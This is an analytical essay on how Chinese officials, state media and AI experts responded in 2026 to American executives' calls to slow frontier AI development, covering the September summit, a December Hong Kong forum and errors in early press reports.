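Liu Shengyu, an engineer at DeepSeek, wrote in a blog post of 13 September that he had no choice but to join "the cruel arms race". The post went viral, and *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of it. Liu writes kernels, the low-level code that lets chips run a model efficiently, and expects AI to match his work within a year. He wrote that if he delayed DeepSeek's training, other companies' models would still end his career. He also said he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the best AI to everyone cheaply. Liu is only one engineer, but his post shows that someone at a leading Chinese laboratory can dislike the race as much as Amodei does without wanting Amodei to set its terms.

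Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst whom Qi also quotes, said that "no company will actually slow down" because each wants the others to stop while it continues.

Very few of the September replies argued that slowing down would be wrong in itself. *AI needs a steering wheel more than it needs brakes* (2026), a China Daily opinion article published on 23 September, came closest, saying the real question was how to develop and govern AI effectively.

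| Objection | Who raised it in September | What might answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal treats China as an enemy | Guo Jiakun, Beijing Daily, Global Times, China Daily | Dropping the chip controls |
| American companies want to protect their lead and profits | Li Yong, Liu Shengyu, Global Times | American companies slowing first, at a visible cost |
| Nobody would keep to it | Ma Jihua | Inspections that each side trusts |
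| Slowing is the wrong aim | China Daily's opinion article | Better evidence that speed itself is dangerous |

### Scepticism outside the state media

Sheehan and Zhuang conclude that much of China's technology and policy community was sceptical about slowing down but had not rejected it. They compare this with the reaction in the United States, where many also doubted the executives' motives or thought the plan unworkable. They draw on the official statements, coverage in Chinese business and technology media, and their conversations with Chinese specialists.

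Much of the business coverage was factual and tracked American executives' positions. Some commentators were more cynical. Zhou (2026), in *U.S. "AI Doomsday"*, a newsletter article on Chinese technology, presents the debate as a fight over who defines "safety" and writes the rules, with the public left out. That criticism applies equally to supporters and opponents of a slowdown.

The article's clearest sign of Chinese interest in a slowdown comes from private conversations, which makes them the most important part of its evidence. Some influential members of the AI policy community told Sheehan and Zhuang that they were increasingly worried about the most advanced systems and saw a slower pace as one possible response. Nobody else can check what these people said, or whether they would say it to a superior. Chinese experts who talk to a Washington think tank are probably keener on cooperation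 than their colleagues, and they may stress common ground to be polite, but they also have less need to repeat the official line in private. The conversations are good evidence that some influential experts hold this view, but they give little indication of how many do. Sheehan and Zhuang say that the wider community is "in no way embracing" a slowdown.

### "Development is paramount"

Chinese experts addressed the slowdown more directly on 2 December, at a forum that the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology held with Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore. Two days earlier, Amodei and Altman had published new essays saying that their companies had slowed internal development in recent months. Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* relays the South China Morning Post's report of the discussion.

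"Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who lectured to the Politburo on AI in 2018 and now directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen. According to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), which is also based on the Post's report, he did not want regulators to restrict AI over "one concern or another". But he would allow restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals.

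Gao's exception overlaps with Amodei's proposal. In his new essay, Amodei asked for a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human help. Such systems might well exceed their designers' limits. But Gao would restrict particular systems once they had a dangerous ability, while Amodei would act earlier, by slowing the process that might produce it.

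Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who chaired the session, warned that the companies building the leading models may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. If he is right, that is a problem for Gao's position, because a rule that applies only to models with dangerous abilities could take effect too late.

Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace of AI development, rather than powerful figures with vested interests. His model was civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation. The comparison only partly supports his case, because regulators must certify an airliner before it carries passengers, and that often takes years. Gong also called for mandatory reporting of AI incidents. He wanted China and the United States to agree on what counts as an accident so that the incident channel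 announced in September could start working.

Xinhua's report of the forum mentions none of this. It covers the opening speeches, including one by the university's council chairman, Harry Shum, who said that the question about AI had moved from what it can do to what it should do. Xinhua often reports conferences this way, so the omission may mean little. Still, if the leadership had wanted to publicise a rebuff to the Americans, Xinhua could have quoted the one from a well-known government adviser.

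### How the first reports misled

ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) said that both presidents had rejected the idea. It cited a post in which Trump wrote that the only guardrail America needed was a strong and smart president, but its only evidence for Xi's position was Guo's answer, which did not mention Xi or say what China would do.

Some reports also attributed a newspaper's words to the government. Stan's headline says "Beijing" called the plan a Cold War script, a phrase that appears in Global Times and Beijing Daily but not in Guo's answer. By December, Faisal was writing that the Foreign Ministry had dismissed the proposals as fearmongering designed to preserve American technological supremacy, but the accusation about supremacy came from the experts in Global Times, not from Guo. Kanchwala's headline described Gao and Gong, an adviser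 and an institute director, as "Chinese leaders".

These errors matter because Americans use China's position to argue against slowing down. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears: America can't slow down unless China does, China won't, and so America can't. Many who make this argument, he writes, admit that they are not experts on China. If they take Guo's remark as proof that China won't slow down, they may never ask Beijing on what terms it would.

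### A proposal without chip controls

If Amodei had asked all leading developers, including the Chinese ones, to slow down together under inspection, and had left out the chip controls, a complaint about confrontation would have looked evasive. A flat refusal would have been fairly strong evidence that Beijing puts speed ahead of safety. Agreement would have been harder to interpret. Beijing might agree to a slowdown of American companies alone without caring about the danger, because China could catch up, but agreeing to an equal slowdown would mean accepting that Chinese developers stay behind. The most informative reply might have been questions from Chinese officials about who would inspect what, since a government needs those details only if it is considering the idea.

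The 2023 open letter that Huang Tiejun signed is a partial precedent, since it asked for a pause on models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, and made no demands aimed at China. The South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* reported that experts in mainland China and Hong Kong supported the letter and warned that progress was "too fast", although some practitioners accused the letter of sowing fear. The experts' support seems sincere, but it was also easy to give because no Chinese company had a model as good as GPT-4, and a pause would have let Chinese companies catch up.

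The Hong Kong forum is a closer test of how Chinese experts would have received a call without chip demands, because press accounts of the November essays concern American legislation and the companies' own actions. Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Faisal, partly to improve its security. The delay was short, but it counted against Ma's prediction that no company would slow down. Gao still objected to a slowdown. The panellists presumably remembered the chip demands from September, so their replies are imperfect evidence, but they suggest that leaving out those demands would have removed the angriest objections without persuading advisers like Gao.

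### The case for going by official policy

There is a good argument that only China's official position counts, because sceptical scholars can't commit the country to anything. Lee points out that neither government agreed to slow anything down at the September summit. Trump wrote beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. The dispute over "super intelligence" showed that his summaries of Chinese positions should be treated with some caution, but Xi said nothing in Washington that contradicted this one. Lee also judges that the Chinese experts and officials who worry about the most advanced AI have much less institutional power than the security services and the economic planners. Neither of those two groups has asked for a slowdown. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed the dangers of AI and called for tighter party control and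 more domestic technology in response.

Lee's view is the better guide to what China will do in the next year or so. The Five-Year Plan, Chen's essay and the Qiushi article are stronger evidence for it than Guo's answer, because officials wrote them to guide other officials and not to rebut an American. The Qiushi article is especially strong evidence because it accepted that AI might threaten human survival and still did not call for slowing down.

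The conversations Sheehan and Zhuang report are more useful for judging what China might discuss in a negotiation. Experts who take the danger seriously could help draft a Chinese position if the leadership ever wanted one, and they would know which inspections Chinese companies could accept. Meanwhile, Chinese companies are moving towards the kind of AI Gao would restrict. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". If officials asked Zhipu to delay that work, that would be much better evidence of interest in a slowdown than anything experts say in private.
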